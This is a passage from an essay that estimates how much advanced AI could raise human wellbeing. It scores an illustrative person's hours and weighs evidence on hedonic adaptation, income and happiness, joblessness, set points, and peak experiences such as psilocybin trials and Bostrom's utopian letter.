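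Counting all work as drudgery would overstate the gain from removing drudgery. Suppose the illustrative person works seven hours a day, of which six are ordinarily good and one goes on tedious paperwork. Turning the hour of paperwork into an ordinarily good one would raise its score from −1 to +1, a gain of 2 units a day. An estimator who scored all seven working hours at −1 would conclude that automating her job could add 14. Her other nine waking hours, seven good and two unpleasant (her commute and an evening hour with a sore back), total +5, so the estimator would also score her whole day at −2 and conclude that her present life is bad for her.

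Automating the whole job could leave her worse off. Her working day and commute take eight hours, with a combined value of 6 − 1 − 1 = +4. If machines take over her job and she spends those eight hours neutrally, her daily total falls from +10 to +6. To break even, she needs the new free time to be worth 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 units an hour, half as much as an ordinarily good hour. The calculation assumes that her income continues and leaves out the other harm that losing a job can do.

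It is therefore better to remove the need to do unpleasant work than to remove all work. Karnofsky describes a more ambitious scenario in which nobody has to work for food or medical care. People still take jobs making art, games and scientific discoveries, or helping others make them. Some of them fail and are disappointed, but they can quit without going hungry.

For many workers today, the main problem is low pay. The United Nations estimates that 284 million people with jobs, 7.9 per cent of everyone employed, lived in extreme poverty in 2025. A farm labourer among them might gain more from doing the same work for four times the pay than from working shorter hours for the same daily wage. The labourer would be in serious trouble if the job were automated and nothing replaced the income.

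### The first line of the calculation

The illustrative person's day has thirteen ordinarily good hours and three unpleasant ones. Removing suffering and drudgery can make those three hours neutral or as good as the rest of her day. The size of the gain depends on which of these happens and on how bad the hours were to begin with.

| Value of each unpleasant hour | Day now | Unpleasant hours become neutral | Unpleasant hours become ordinarily good |
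|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +10 | +13 (1.3 times) | +16 (1.6 times) |
| −3 | +4 | +13 (3.25 times) | +16 (4 times) |

She would accept an hour at −3 only in return for three more hours of ordinary good time. Her diary and her U-index of 19 per cent are the same in both rows, but the full repair multiplies her welfare by 1.6 in one and by 4 in the other. The gain in units differs less, at 6 and 12. If her bad hours were worse than about −4.3 each, her days would total less than zero and the ratio would be meaningless. An estimate based only on the share of unpleasant time therefore leaves out how bad that time is, which matters most. Anyone who thinks that suffering outweighs happiness would give these hours even more weight.

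For someone whose bad hours consist of paperwork, a commute and a sore back, −1 seems reasonable. Her cautious figure is then +13, based only on the assumption that the bad hours stop being bad. The figure is +16 if she also fills those hours with things she enjoys about as much as the rest of her day. This is quite likely for the hours with a sore back, since she would probably spend the evening as she does now, but without the pain. It is less certain for the hours she no longer spends on paperwork and commuting.

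Multiplying the 1.6 by the 14 per cent gain from curing all illness, to get a ratio of 1.8, would double-count her sore back, which the table already includes as one of her three bad hours. Better health could also improve her good hours. If her thirteen good hours each became a tenth better because she slept well and had more energy, she would gain another 1.3 units. The table omits this gain, so it probably understates what good health would do for her.

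She is also luckier than many people, and an average doesn't show how much worse off some of them are. In a group of ten people whose daily totals average +10, nine might have fourteen good hours and two unpleasant ones, for a total of +12 each. The tenth, who has severe depression, might have four good hours and twelve unpleasant ones, for a total of −8. If every unpleasant hour becomes ordinarily good, all ten reach +16. The average rises by a factor of 1.6, as it does for the illustrative person, but the nine gain 4 units each and the tenth gains 24, which is 40 per cent of the total gain. If his unpleasant hours counted as −3 instead of −1, he would start at −32 and gain 48.

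He is not a rare case. Amodei writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that hundreds of millions of people have a very low quality of life because of conditions such as addiction, depression and schizophrenia. A quality ratio for the average person reflects almost nothing about their lives, so an estimate of the minimum gain needs a separate figure for people whose lives are mostly suffering. That figure has to be in units rather than a ratio, because many of their totals may start below zero.

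### What AI could remove and what depends on politics

Amodei's October 2024 essay is an early and detailed statement of the hope that AI could remove most of these harms. He later described it in *The Adolescence of Technology* as a dream of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks, so it depends on much the same condition as the estimate here. He is most confident about medicine. He guesses that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, which would be enough to prevent or treat nearly all infectious disease, eliminate most cancer and cure most mental illness.

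Amodei argues that a lack of ideas limits progress in biology more than a lack of money or equipment. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come much sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks such discoveries might come at least ten times as fast if millions of AI systems could each do the work of an excellent biologist. He doubts that they could come a hundred times as fast, because cells take time to grow and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

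Many biologists have been more sceptical, pointing out that AI can analyse data but cannot make poor data better. Amodei replies that he means AI that also designs and directs experiments. That answers the objection if progress is held back by a shortage of good experiments, but not if most of the delay comes from waiting many years to see what happens to patients, as it might for a treatment meant to prevent dementia.

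The cancer forecast shows how much depends on AI speeding up progress. Amodei notes that death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for several decades, and he thinks reductions of 95 per cent or more are possible. At 2 per cent a year, the rate would fall by 64 per cent in 50 years and by 87 per cent in 100. A fall of 95 per cent would take almost 150 years. Compressing a century of progress at that rate into a shorter period would eliminate most deaths from cancer, as he says, but AI would have to deliver more progress than that to reach 95 per cent.

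Mental illness matters more for quality of life, but Amodei's case there is weaker. He says he is not an expert in psychiatric disease and offers his forecast as a guess. He can't extrapolate from a falling trend, because the GBD rates for depression and anxiety have been rising. He also expects treatments for everyday problems such as irritability and poor concentration. He lists diabetes, obesity, heart disease and autoimmune disease as other treatable ailments, but not back pain, the largest single cause of disability. A general speedup in medicine might well help with back pain, but he gives no specific reason to expect a cure.

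Much illness is preventable without new discoveries. People and governments can change the 88 risk factors behind nearly half of all lost healthy years, and high blood pressure alone accounts for 8.4 per cent of the total. Better drugs would help, but so would cleaner air, less smoking and clinics that people can reach. AI might make these improvements cheaper, but governments would still have to pass any laws on air pollution.

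New treatments also have to reach people. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits from AI could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and notes that campaigns have eradicated smallpox and come close with polio. Ordinary public spending gives less reason for optimism. The United Nations reports that, across countries with comparable data, the poorest fifth of the population receives on average 18 per cent of government health spending, but 32 per cent of direct cash and similar transfers.

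Amodei is less confident about poverty than about medicine, because economies involve corruption, weak institutions and people who may distrust good advice. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20 per cent a year in the developing world. At that rate, annual income per person in sub-Saharan Africa would rise from about $2,000 to $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten, or by less if the population grew. Even $5,000 would take most people there well past $3 a day, if they received a reasonable share of it.

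In 2026 the world is far from that path. According to the World Bank, progress against extreme poverty has stalled, and without stronger economic growth per person, more people will be extremely poor in 2030 than now. *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler, 2026) finds that over half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is increasing, often because of conflict and weak governance. Grants from rich countries for reducing poverty fell by 8.7 per cent between 2023 and 2024. Rapid progress in AI has not so far been enough to restart the decline in poverty, though this doesn't show that AI can't help. The same check isn't possible yet for health, because the latest GBD estimates stop at 2023, before Amodei wrote his essay.

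AI seems less likely to remove violence by itself than anything else on Karnofsky's list. Amodei sees no strong reason AI will favour peace or democracy, since it can help both sides in a conflict and makes propaganda and surveillance easier. A lower bound that includes an end to war therefore depends on political as well as technical achievements.

If AI can do the dull tasks, the technical part of removing unwanted work is solved, but somebody still has to decide who gets the free time. Amodei expects that, as long as AI can do only 90 per cent of a job, people will become more productive at the remaining 10 per cent, and that part will expand to keep almost everyone employed. That would be good for wages, but people may work just as many hours as before. In the longer run, he expects AI to become so cheap and capable that the present economic system no longer makes sense, and he suspects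 that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer. In the meantime, most countries have little support in place for people who lose their jobs. In 2023, only 16.7 per cent of unemployed people worldwide had any unemployment protection, according to the United Nations.

Curing the illustrative person's back pain would raise her day from +10 to +11 if the evening hour became neutral, and to +12 if it became as good as her others. The rest of the gain depends mainly on her employer. If software does her paperwork and she goes home an hour earlier, or if she works from home and stops commuting, she gets most of the way to +16. If her employer fills the freed hour with more paperwork and still wants her in the office, she stays at +12.

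## Checking whether the gains would last

The totals of +13 and +16 assume that an hour without back pain will feel as good in ten years as it did in the first week. But people get used to things, and the relief of a cure or a shorter working week may fade until they feel about as happy as before. If it faded completely, the illustrative person would return to +10, with a quality ratio of 1, however many of her problems AI had solved.

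Psychologists call this process adaptation, or the hedonic treadmill, and the level of happiness to which a person tends to return is her set point. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, describe a classical version of the theory in which lasting changes in wellbeing are impossible. But adaptation may also be partial. If a change first adds *G* units to her day and adaptation then removes a fraction *f* of the gain, her daily total settles at

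10 + (1 − *f*) × *G*

With the full gain of 6 units, she ends at +16 if *f* is 0, +13 if *f* is 0.5 and +10 if *f* is 1.

She rates the evening hour with a sore back at −1 after years of back pain, so that score already includes any effect of getting used to the pain. We don't know whether she would also get used to living without it.

### People before and after a major change

The most famous evidence for the treadmill is a 1978 study by Philip Brickman and his colleagues, which compared lottery winners with people paralysed in accidents. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* lists it among the most cited studies in the field. The 22 winners were not significantly happier than a control group, while the paralysed people were less happy than the controls but not as miserable as one might expect. However, the researchers interviewed people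 only after the event, so they couldn't tell how happy anyone had been before it. The paralysed people may have started out happier than average, for example, if outgoing people are both happier and more likely to do things that injure the spine.

A panel study avoids this problem by interviewing the same people every year. *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) used more than 130,000 yearly answers from a West German panel that ran from 1984 to 2003. It compared each person's life satisfaction after an event with their satisfaction at other times, holding constant income, health, age and several other factors. The table gives the change, in points on a 0 to 10 scale, for people who stayed unemployed, widowed or married.

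| Event | People | First year | Second year | Third year | Five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, men | 1,087 | −0.76 | −0.78 | −0.59 | −0.52 |
| Unemployment, women | 1,019 | −0.53 | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.15 |
| Widowhood, men | 123 | −1.02 | −0.21 | −0.27 | +0.31 |
| Widowhood, women | 377 | −1.02 | −0.32 | 0.00 | +0.32 |
| Marriage, men | 1,076 | +0.31 | +0.12 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
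| Marriage, women | 1,031 | +0.39 | +0.18 | −0.01 | −0.16 |

The death of a partner hurt most at first, but by the third year the researchers could no longer detect a clear loss. The benefit of marriage was smaller and disappeared about as quickly. Men who stayed unemployed, however, showed little sign of recovering. Unemployed women's satisfaction seemed to recover after four years, but by then the sample was tiny, with only 33 observations at five years or more.

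The recovery from bereavement may look better than it was, because the researchers compared women's later satisfaction with "other times" that included the year before their husbands died, when it was already about half a point down. In *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, Lucas, Clark and colleagues followed over 24,000 people for 15 years. On average, people drifted back towards their earlier satisfaction after marrying or losing a partner, but years later, those who had reacted strongly at first were still far from where they had started.

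Disability is a closer comparison for the minimum estimate, because so much of that estimate comes from curing illness. Two panel studies followed 679 and 272 people from before they acquired a long-term disability until several years afterwards. Their happiness fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little. (A drop of one standard deviation would take a typical person below about 84 per cent of the population.) *Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) estimates a larger recovery, of about 30 to 50 per cent of the loss, depending on how severe the disability is. *Chronic disease onset and wellbeing development* reports that life satisfaction drops by 0.18 points when a chronic disease begins, then trends slightly upward. None of these results fits the idea that people always return to their original level of wellbeing.

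Most of this evidence concerns life satisfaction, whereas the illustrative person's total is a sum of felt hours. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined 188 publications covering 65,911 people and found that most life events affect how people judge their lives more than how they feel. *The differential impact of major life events on cognitive and affective wellbeing* (Kettlewell, Morris and colleagues, 2019) compared 18 events in the lives of about 14,000 Australians and found a similar pattern. People's feelings were back to normal within two years of every positive event. Illness, injury, separation and large financial losses did lasting harm to both their feelings and life satisfaction.

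People seem to adapt more fully to good events than to bad ones, which is fairly encouraging for the minimum estimate. If people never fully adapt to a disability, preventing it makes a lasting difference to their lives. Taking another 30 to 50 per cent off the illustrative person's gain would be pessimistic, because her bad hours are already the ones that remain after she has adapted. Even then, she would keep between 3 and 4.2 of the 6 units and settle between +13 and +14.2. The same evidence counts against any plan to make people happier through a steady supply of good events.

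### Income and the Easterlin paradox

Within a country, richer people are happier on average than poorer people. Yet the economist Richard Easterlin observed that Americans had not become clearly more satisfied as the country grew richer. If economic growth adds so little to people's satisfaction, the enormous growth that people expect from AI might add little too.

The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued in 2008 that there is no paradox. They said that people in rich countries are more satisfied than people in poor ones, by about as much as the difference between rich and poor people within a country would predict, and that satisfaction tends to rise in countries whose economies grow. Easterlin replied that satisfaction falls in recessions and rises in recoveries, but that this link disappears over periods of ten years or more. The dispute is partly about which countries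 and years to include, but both sides accept that satisfaction in the United States has not risen with income. Another response is that people have become happier but now rate their lives more strictly, which could explain part of the American result.

If the flat trend is real, adaptation may explain part of it. Clark and colleagues mention a 1971 survey by Bernard van Praag, who found that the more people had earned in the past, the larger the income they described as "good" or "sufficient". Comparison may explain another part. *Economic development and emotional well-being* describes the theory that wellbeing depends on people's position relative to others, which growth needn't improve. Growth can't raise everyone's rank, because a quarter of the population will always be in the bottom quarter. If a woman is pleased with her home because it is bigger than her friends' homes, doubling the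 size of everybody's home leaves her rank unchanged.

Some benefits of money don't depend on having more than other people. *Income and Well-Being* compared the incomes of Chinese individuals with the average incomes of their counties. People with higher incomes were happier, more satisfied and had fewer negative emotions. People in richer counties also had fewer negative emotions but were not measurably happier or more satisfied. The researchers point out that hunger and cold hurt regardless of what the neighbours have. The data can't rule out an effect of county income on happiness, but the pattern suggests that general abundance relieves misery more than it increases happiness.

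The best recent evidence on income and day-to-day feelings comes from two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth, who had published opposite results. In 2010, Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 answers to a US telephone survey. Respondents answered yes or no when asked whether they had experienced feelings such as enjoyment, worry and sadness during much of the previous day. Happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off. In 2021, Killingsworth's *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* found no such plateau. He had asked 33,391 employed Americans at random moments to rate how they felt on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good", and collected over 1.7 million ratings. Each doubling of income went with about the same increase in happiness, even well above $200,000.

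The two men then reanalysed the second dataset together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). They divided people at each income level by how happy they were. Among the least happy 15 per cent or so, happiness rose with income up to $100,000 and then flattened, as it had in the telephone survey. In the middle of the range it kept rising steadily, and among the happiest 30 per cent it rose faster above $100,000 than below. Averaging all the groups produced a straight line because the flat part and the steep part offset each other.

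The telephone survey had missed this because high scores were too easy to get. People with high incomes got 89 per cent of the maximum score for positive feelings, which left little room to distinguish a contented person from a very happy one, so the survey had in effect measured unhappiness. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that the misery that remains at incomes above $100,000 comes from things money doesn't fix, such as heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression.

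The effect of income is small in any case. The correlation between happiness and the logarithm of income was 0.09, so income accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation between people. On a 100-point scale, the typical person in a household with $250,000 a year was only about five points happier than the typical person in one with $15,000. That income gap is roughly four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to about 1.2 points. At the same rate, making everyone a hundred times richer would add about eight points, and less if some of the effect comes from being richer than other people. In the telephone survey, a headache made more than three times as much difference as a fourfold difference in income.

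Money may affect happiness even less than these small numbers suggest. Killingsworth and colleagues compared different people at one time, so they can't rule out that cheerfulness raises income. Their sample consisted of employed adults, and only 1.2 per cent had household incomes above $500,000. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* cites several analyses of American and German time-use data that found no relationship between income and daily happiness. Growth alone is therefore a poor reason to expect much better lives. If AI makes people substantially happier, it will probably do so through what the money pays for, such as effective treatment for pain and depression.

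### When nobody needs to work

A job gives people a reason to get up, company, a place in society and the feeling that others need them, and ending the need to work might take some of these away along with the drudgery. Unemployment is the most worrying precedent, because it is one of the few changes people hardly adapt to. Clark and colleagues held household income constant, so lower pay alone can't explain the losses they measured. They also found that having been laid off did no lasting damage once they accounted for whether people were currently working, so most of the harm seems to come from being without a job rather than from having lost one.

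Unemployment also carries a stigma that would weaken if hardly anyone had to work. Andrew Clark found in an earlier British study that losing work hurt men less when more people around them were also unemployed. But losing daily structure could be just as bad when everybody loses it.

Retirement is a more encouraging precedent. Kettlewell and colleagues found that it raised life satisfaction for years but didn't make people feel better from day to day. Retired people have usually chosen to stop working, or at least expected to, and most have a pension and a working life to look back on, unlike a twenty-year-old who never needs a job.

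People who win enough in a lottery can stop working at any age. Economists who surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw found that winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives than comparable players who had won less. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. This is much better evidence than Brickman's study of 22 winners, because chance decides who gets the money. But a winner who stops working still has friends with jobs, and she may enjoy being richer than they are.

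Cash-transfer trials are also well controlled, but they change participants' lives less. In an American trial that ended in 2023, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about an hour and twenty minutes a week less than the comparison group, and their mental health improved in the first year but not after that. They knew the money would stop and they would need their jobs when it did.

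| Situation | Income | Did the person choose it? | Do people of the same age still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Usually falls | Rarely | Mostly yes |
| Retirement | Pension | Often | Mostly no |
| Lottery win | Rises permanently | Yes, if she then stops work | Yes |
| Cash-transfer trial | Rises for a few years | Yes, but few stop work | Yes |
| Nobody needs to work | Secure, if the gains are shared | No | Only if they want to |

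None of these precedents matches the last row, in which a whole society changes at once and permanently. Schools, friendships and standards of success would have time to adjust, but lottery studies can't show how well they would. Weekends are perhaps the closest example of free time that most people share. In the telephone survey, the difference in well-being between weekends and weekdays was about as large as that associated with a fourfold difference in income. However, weekends may be pleasant partly because they interrupt the week.

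The unemployment figures give a rough idea of how much could go wrong. The men in the German panel rated their lives about 7.2 on average, and unemployment lowered that by 0.76 points. If the neutral point is 2, they lost 15 per cent of their welfare, and the same proportional loss would bring the illustrative person down from +16 to about +13.6. If the neutral point is 5, the loss is 35 per cent and she ends at about +10.4, hardly better off than she is now. These conversions from life satisfaction to hours are crude, but they suggest that badly managed free time could cancel most of the gain from removing suffering and drudgery. These surveys don't settle whether a life without necessary work can have a purpose.

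### Whether the set point itself can move

Better circumstances may leave a person's usual mood roughly where it was. But usual mood varies greatly from person to person, and if it could be raised directly, adaptation would no longer return people to the old level.

Countries differ in how highly their people rate their lives, and these differences can change. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest World Happiness Report rankings, which are based on average answers to the Cantril ladder from 2023 to 2025. Finland came first for the ninth year in a row with 7.764 (Smithsonian magazine, *Finland Is Named the Happiest Country in the World*, 2026). Afghanistan came last, and Mappr (2026) gives its score as 1.446, down from about 3.8 a decade earlier. Genes don't change that fast, so any set points Afghans inherited did not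 keep their ratings from falling amid war, poverty and repression.

Happiness can also rise, and according to FOX 13's *World's happiest countries 2026 revealed; here's where US ranks* (2026), it has improved in more countries than it has declined. DW's *Finland tops happiness index* (2026) gives the report's explanations for the Nordic countries' lead (wealth, equality, strong welfare systems and long lives) and attributes Costa Rica's fourth place to strong social and family ties. Other countries might acquire good institutions and close families too. But the ladder measures how people judge their lives, and Latin American countries usually do better on questions about positive feelings than their ladder scores would suggest. Even Finland's average is below 8, so national averages can't show how good life could be for a person with every advantage.

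Twin studies are the main evidence that set points are hard to shift. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people, so if identical twins are more alike in happiness, genes are probably part of the reason. The simplest estimate of heritability is twice the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins. Correlations of 0.50 and 0.25, for example, would give a heritability of 50 per cent. In a 1996 American study, David Lykken and Auke Tellegen estimated that genes account for about half of the differences in wellbeing at any one time and nearly 80 per cent of the differences that persist for years. They concluded that adaptation is quick, complete and inevitable.

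That conclusion doesn't follow from their figures. Heritability measures how much of the difference between people comes from genes under current conditions, and new conditions can change everyone. Height is even more heritable than happiness, yet people in many countries are much taller than their great-grandparents because they ate better as children. The panel studies also contradict the claim that adaptation is inevitable. *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps* summarises a revised theory in which people have different set points, mostly above neutral, that can change. If genes strongly influence usual mood, they must do so through something in the brain, which medicine may also learn to act on.

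Some people already have a much higher usual mood than others. Psychiatrists call people hyperthymic if they are cheerful, energetic and confident for most of their lives. Surveys identify a broader group of happy people. In the German panel, 7 to 8 per cent of answers were 10 out of 10, although some of the people who gave them may have given a lower answer the next year. In the phone study, the happiest people at each income level were far happier than the typical person, by more than income could explain.

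Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, is a more extreme and better understood example. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov et al., 2019) describes her case without naming her. At 66 she took nothing stronger than paracetamol after a thumb operation that normally causes considerable pain. She had broken bones and burned herself without pain all her life. She scored zero on questionnaires for both anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. Her doctors describe her as happy, talkative and optimistic.

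Her body makes an enzyme called FAAH, which breaks down anandamide, a natural substance that acts on the same receptors as cannabis and affects pain and mood. She carries a common variant that makes the enzyme less active, and also lacks a short piece of DNA nearby, in a gene the researchers named *FAAH-OUT*. With less of the enzyme at work, anandamide builds up. Her blood contained about 70 per cent more anandamide than that of four people in a comparison group, and about three times as much of two related substances. Her son also lacks the piece of DNA but doesn't carry the common variant, and he is only partly insensitive to pain.

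Someone who has been cheerful for decades is better evidence of what a human brain can sustain than a single hour of bliss is. She has had plenty of time to get used to feeling good, and her happiness evidently doesn't depend on a contrast with bad months or use up something that later runs out. One such person is enough to show that lasting happiness at that level is possible.

It is much harder to conclude that other people could reach the same level, or would want to. Cameron often noticed a burn only when she smelled it, and her hip wore out without hurting enough to warn her. She also forgets words mid-sentence and loses her keys, which the same genes may also cause. Her doctors noticed her because she was unusual and doing well. The journal would not have reported on someone with the same genes who had died of an injury she didn't feel. Habib and colleagues found one other person with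 a similar deletion in a large genetic database, a Colombian man without the common variant, but they don't know how he experiences pain.

Attempts to copy the effect with a drug have so far failed. One drug that blocked FAAH didn't relieve knee pain, and another caused acute neurological illness in a trial. A follow-up study, *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, found that the activity of several other genes also differed in Cameron, including one linked to anxiety and one that affects the body's natural opioids. Her temperament may therefore depend on a combination of changes that no drug aimed at a single enzyme could reproduce. Her score of zero on the questionnaires also means only that she had no symptoms of anxiety or depression, and doesn't show how much joy she felt.

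### The second line of the calculation

Suppose that medicine eventually learns to raise a person's usual mood without dulling her memory or her sense of danger. The illustrative person has already lost her three unpleasant hours, and now each of her 16 waking hours rises from +1 to +1.5. She would give up three ordinarily good hours for two of these. They are not ecstatic, only the kind of hours she has now when she has slept well and is in a good mood for no particular reason. Her daily total is

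16 × (+1.5) = +24

The new total of +24 is 2.4 times her present +10. Of the 14 extra units, 6 come from removing suffering and drudgery and 8 from the better mood.

The +24 is less certain than the +16. Nobody has measured cheerful people on this scale, so the value of 1.5 is an assumption about how much better their hours are. Life satisfaction scores can't confirm it, because they stop at 10. The estimate also depends on a treatment that doesn't yet exist and would have to keep working for decades. If she got used to it and her hours fell halfway back, to +1.25 each, her total would be +20, twice what it is now.

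## Estimating higher levels from people's best experiences

The total of +24 came from giving the illustrative person more of the mood she is in after a good night's sleep. Most people can remember hours far better than that, such as the night they fell in love or the first hour with a newborn child. If people could have many more hours like those, the gain might be much larger than any counted so far. Its size depends on how good such hours are and how much of a life they could fill.

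### The argument from the best moments

*Letter from Utopia* (Bostrom, 2008) makes the case as a letter to present-day humans from someone living in a far better future. The narrator asks readers to recall a moment of bliss, such as a burst of inspiration, a triumph shared with friends or a conversation on a terrace at night. In the best of these moments, people may think that they had no idea life could be like this, but within an hour or so the "soot of ordinary life" has covered the experience. The narrator claims that such a moment is no closer to his own life than the word "sun", written in yellow ink, is to the actual sun.

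The letter is fiction, so the narrator's happiness isn't evidence of anything. But the argument behind it doesn't depend on him:

1. Some moments are far better than ordinary life.
2. These moments are states of a physical brain.
3. Such states are therefore possible, and the upper bound for an hour of human life is at least that high.
4. Nothing shows that the best moments so far are the best possible.
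5. Much better states are therefore probably possible, and people could spend much of their lives in them.

Almost everyone accepts that some moments are better than others, so the doubtful part of step 1 is whether some are far better. Step 2 is well supported, because drugs and epileptic seizures can cause bliss. Even people who believe the mind is more than the brain can accept that bliss depends on brain activity. Step 3 follows because anything that has happened is possible.

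Step 4 is true but doesn't prove much, because nothing shows that better moments are possible either. Step 5 is conjecture. Its supporters can argue that natural selection shaped the brain for survival and reproduction, so it would be a coincidence if the brain also produced the best experiences that matter can support. Small changes in brain chemistry already make a large difference to how people feel, and people have tried only a few of the possible changes. But pleasure may be like sprinting, where someone already at full speed can't go twice as fast without a different body. Stronger feelings might also be possible without people valuing them much more than the ones they have now, in which case human values would set the limit rather than physics.

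Step 5 also combines two claims, that experiences could be much better than the best so far and that people could have very good experiences much more often. The calculation below relies only on the second claim. It estimates what a life would be worth if it had more hours as good as some that people may already have had.

### Miah's reply

Bostrom wrote the first version of his letter in about 2006 and was still revising it in 2020. Andy Miah (2007) answered an early version with *Letter to Utopia, v1.0*, a letter from the present signed "Your Previous Self". He thanks his correspondent but points out that people today are nowhere near peace and that prosperity is very unevenly distributed. He isn't sure it has ever occurred to him that a life of uninterrupted bliss would be better.

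Miah's main objection is that Bostrom's "ecstasy of love" sounds like young love, which is only one kind. Miah has been with the same partner for some time and feels that their love grows stronger every day. They have also been through hardship together, and he can't easily separate the bliss from the hardship. He thinks a lifetime of kidney stones is worth avoiding but the hardship of raising a child is worth having, and he would like to keep most of his own hardships because they have been more like raising a child. He adds that he has learned something from extremely banal moments and doesn't think of his life in terms of its best experience.

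This is a good objection to a life made up entirely of peaks, but a weaker objection to a life that simply has more of them. A father who spends an hour and a half of each day in great joy can still sit up at night with a sick child. Miah's love may also be deep because of difficulties the couple have already overcome, and they would still have that history if the rest of their life together were easy. People who grew up in an easier world would have no such history. They might need demanding projects of their own choosing to form equally deep relationships, and it isn't obvious that these would work as well.

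In a postscript, Miah jokes that a second letter has arrived, apparently from the successors of Bostrom's narrator. They write that it has all gone wrong and that people should ignore the first letter. The joke is fair because a fictional narrator can claim anything, so the case has to rest on experiences that real people have had.

### How much better the best moments are

*The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023) is the most direct attempt to quantify how intense people's best experiences are. "Valence" is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels, and a distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are more common than they would be on a bell curve. The hypothesis is that the most intense pleasures and pains people can have are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and common enough to matter. Many researchers who use scales from 0 to 10 implicitly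 assume that the most intense are about 10 times as intense as the mildest.

The idea grew out of work at the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a San Francisco organisation. QRI's earlier write-up, *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, relied on people's accounts of extreme states, on how inventors of pain scales describe their scales, and on a pilot survey. One of these inventors, Schmidt, ranked insect stings based on being stung himself. He judged that one harvester ant sting hurts as much as ten honey bee stings, and one bullet ant sting as much as ten harvester ant stings, which would make a bullet ant sting 100 times as painful as a honey bee sting. This is one person's judgment about pain, and pleasure may not have the same range. Extreme pain may have been more useful for survival than extreme pleasure, because a single injury can kill an animal but no single meal can guarantee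 that it survives.

The pilot survey also covered pleasure. In 2019, the researchers paid people $1.75 each to take it on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. After removing 13 likely bots, they had 97 respondents. Respondents described their most pleasurable and most painful experiences, rated them from 0 to 10, and estimated how many times as intense the top experience of each kind was as the second. The median ratio was 2 for both.

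Gómez-Emilsson and Percy get from 2 to 100 by supposing that the rest of the range consists of steps of similar size, and say that about six would be enough. Six doublings give only 64, so reaching 100 would take seven. More seriously, nobody measured the steps further down. Suppose a person's best experience has an intensity of 10, the second best has 5, and the rest run from 4.9 down to 1 in tiny steps. The top two differ by a factor of 2, but the whole range spans only a factor of 10. The gap at the top may well be unusually large, since people tend to pick as their best an experience that stood out from the others.

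Even with a range of 100, a peak hour would be worth fewer than 100 ordinary good hours, because the range starts at the mildest pleasure. If an ordinary good hour is 10 times as good as an hour of the mildest pleasure, a peak hour is worth 10 ordinary ones, but if it is about 33 times as good, a peak hour is worth only about 3. The heavy-tailed hypothesis does not determine which of these ratios is right.

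Respondents' ratings also conflict with their direct comparisons. Someone might rate her two greatest pleasures at 10 and 8, which implies a ratio of 1.25, and then say that the best was twice as intense. In 88 per cent of the usable answers about pleasure, the stated ratio was higher than the one implied by the ratings. The researchers suspect that people squeeze a wide range of intense experiences into the top of the scale, so that the step from 9 to 10 might be ten times as large as it looks. They may be right, but people can also say "twice as good" loosely to mean "clearly better". The researchers acknowledge the risk of hyperbole and suggest testing for it in a larger survey.

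They also compared the answers with simulated people whose experiences followed either a bell curve or a lognormal distribution, which has a heavier tail. The lognormal distribution fitted better. But they first rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison tested the pattern of the ratios and not their size. A few respondents who used large numbers carelessly could have produced a similar pattern. QRI, which had proposed the hypothesis, also funded the survey and gave it ethical approval. The result does little more than justify running a better study.

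The paper suggests asking people how many reasonably pleasant days they would exchange for bland ones to get one more day as good as their best. Their answers would come close to supplying the missing number. Asking about hours instead of days would fit the illustrative person's scale.

### Bliss from drugs, seizures and meditation

In drug trials, researchers know when the experience will happen and can be in the room. In one trial at Johns Hopkins University, Roland Griffiths and his colleagues gave 18 healthy adults psilocybin, the main psychoactive substance in magic mushrooms. The volunteers came for five eight-hour sessions about a month apart. They took a placebo in one session and a different dose of psilocybin in each of the other four, without knowing which they were getting. Most of the time they lay on a couch with an eye mask and headphones, while two monitors kept them company.

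After the highest dose, 10 of the 18 volunteers met the researchers' criteria for a "complete" mystical experience, which included high scores for unity, sacredness and a deeply positive mood. None did after the placebo. A month after each session, they rated how meaningful it had been on a scale from 1 to 8, where 7 meant among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives and 8 meant the single most meaningful. The average was 3.3 for the placebo and 6.7 for the highest dose.

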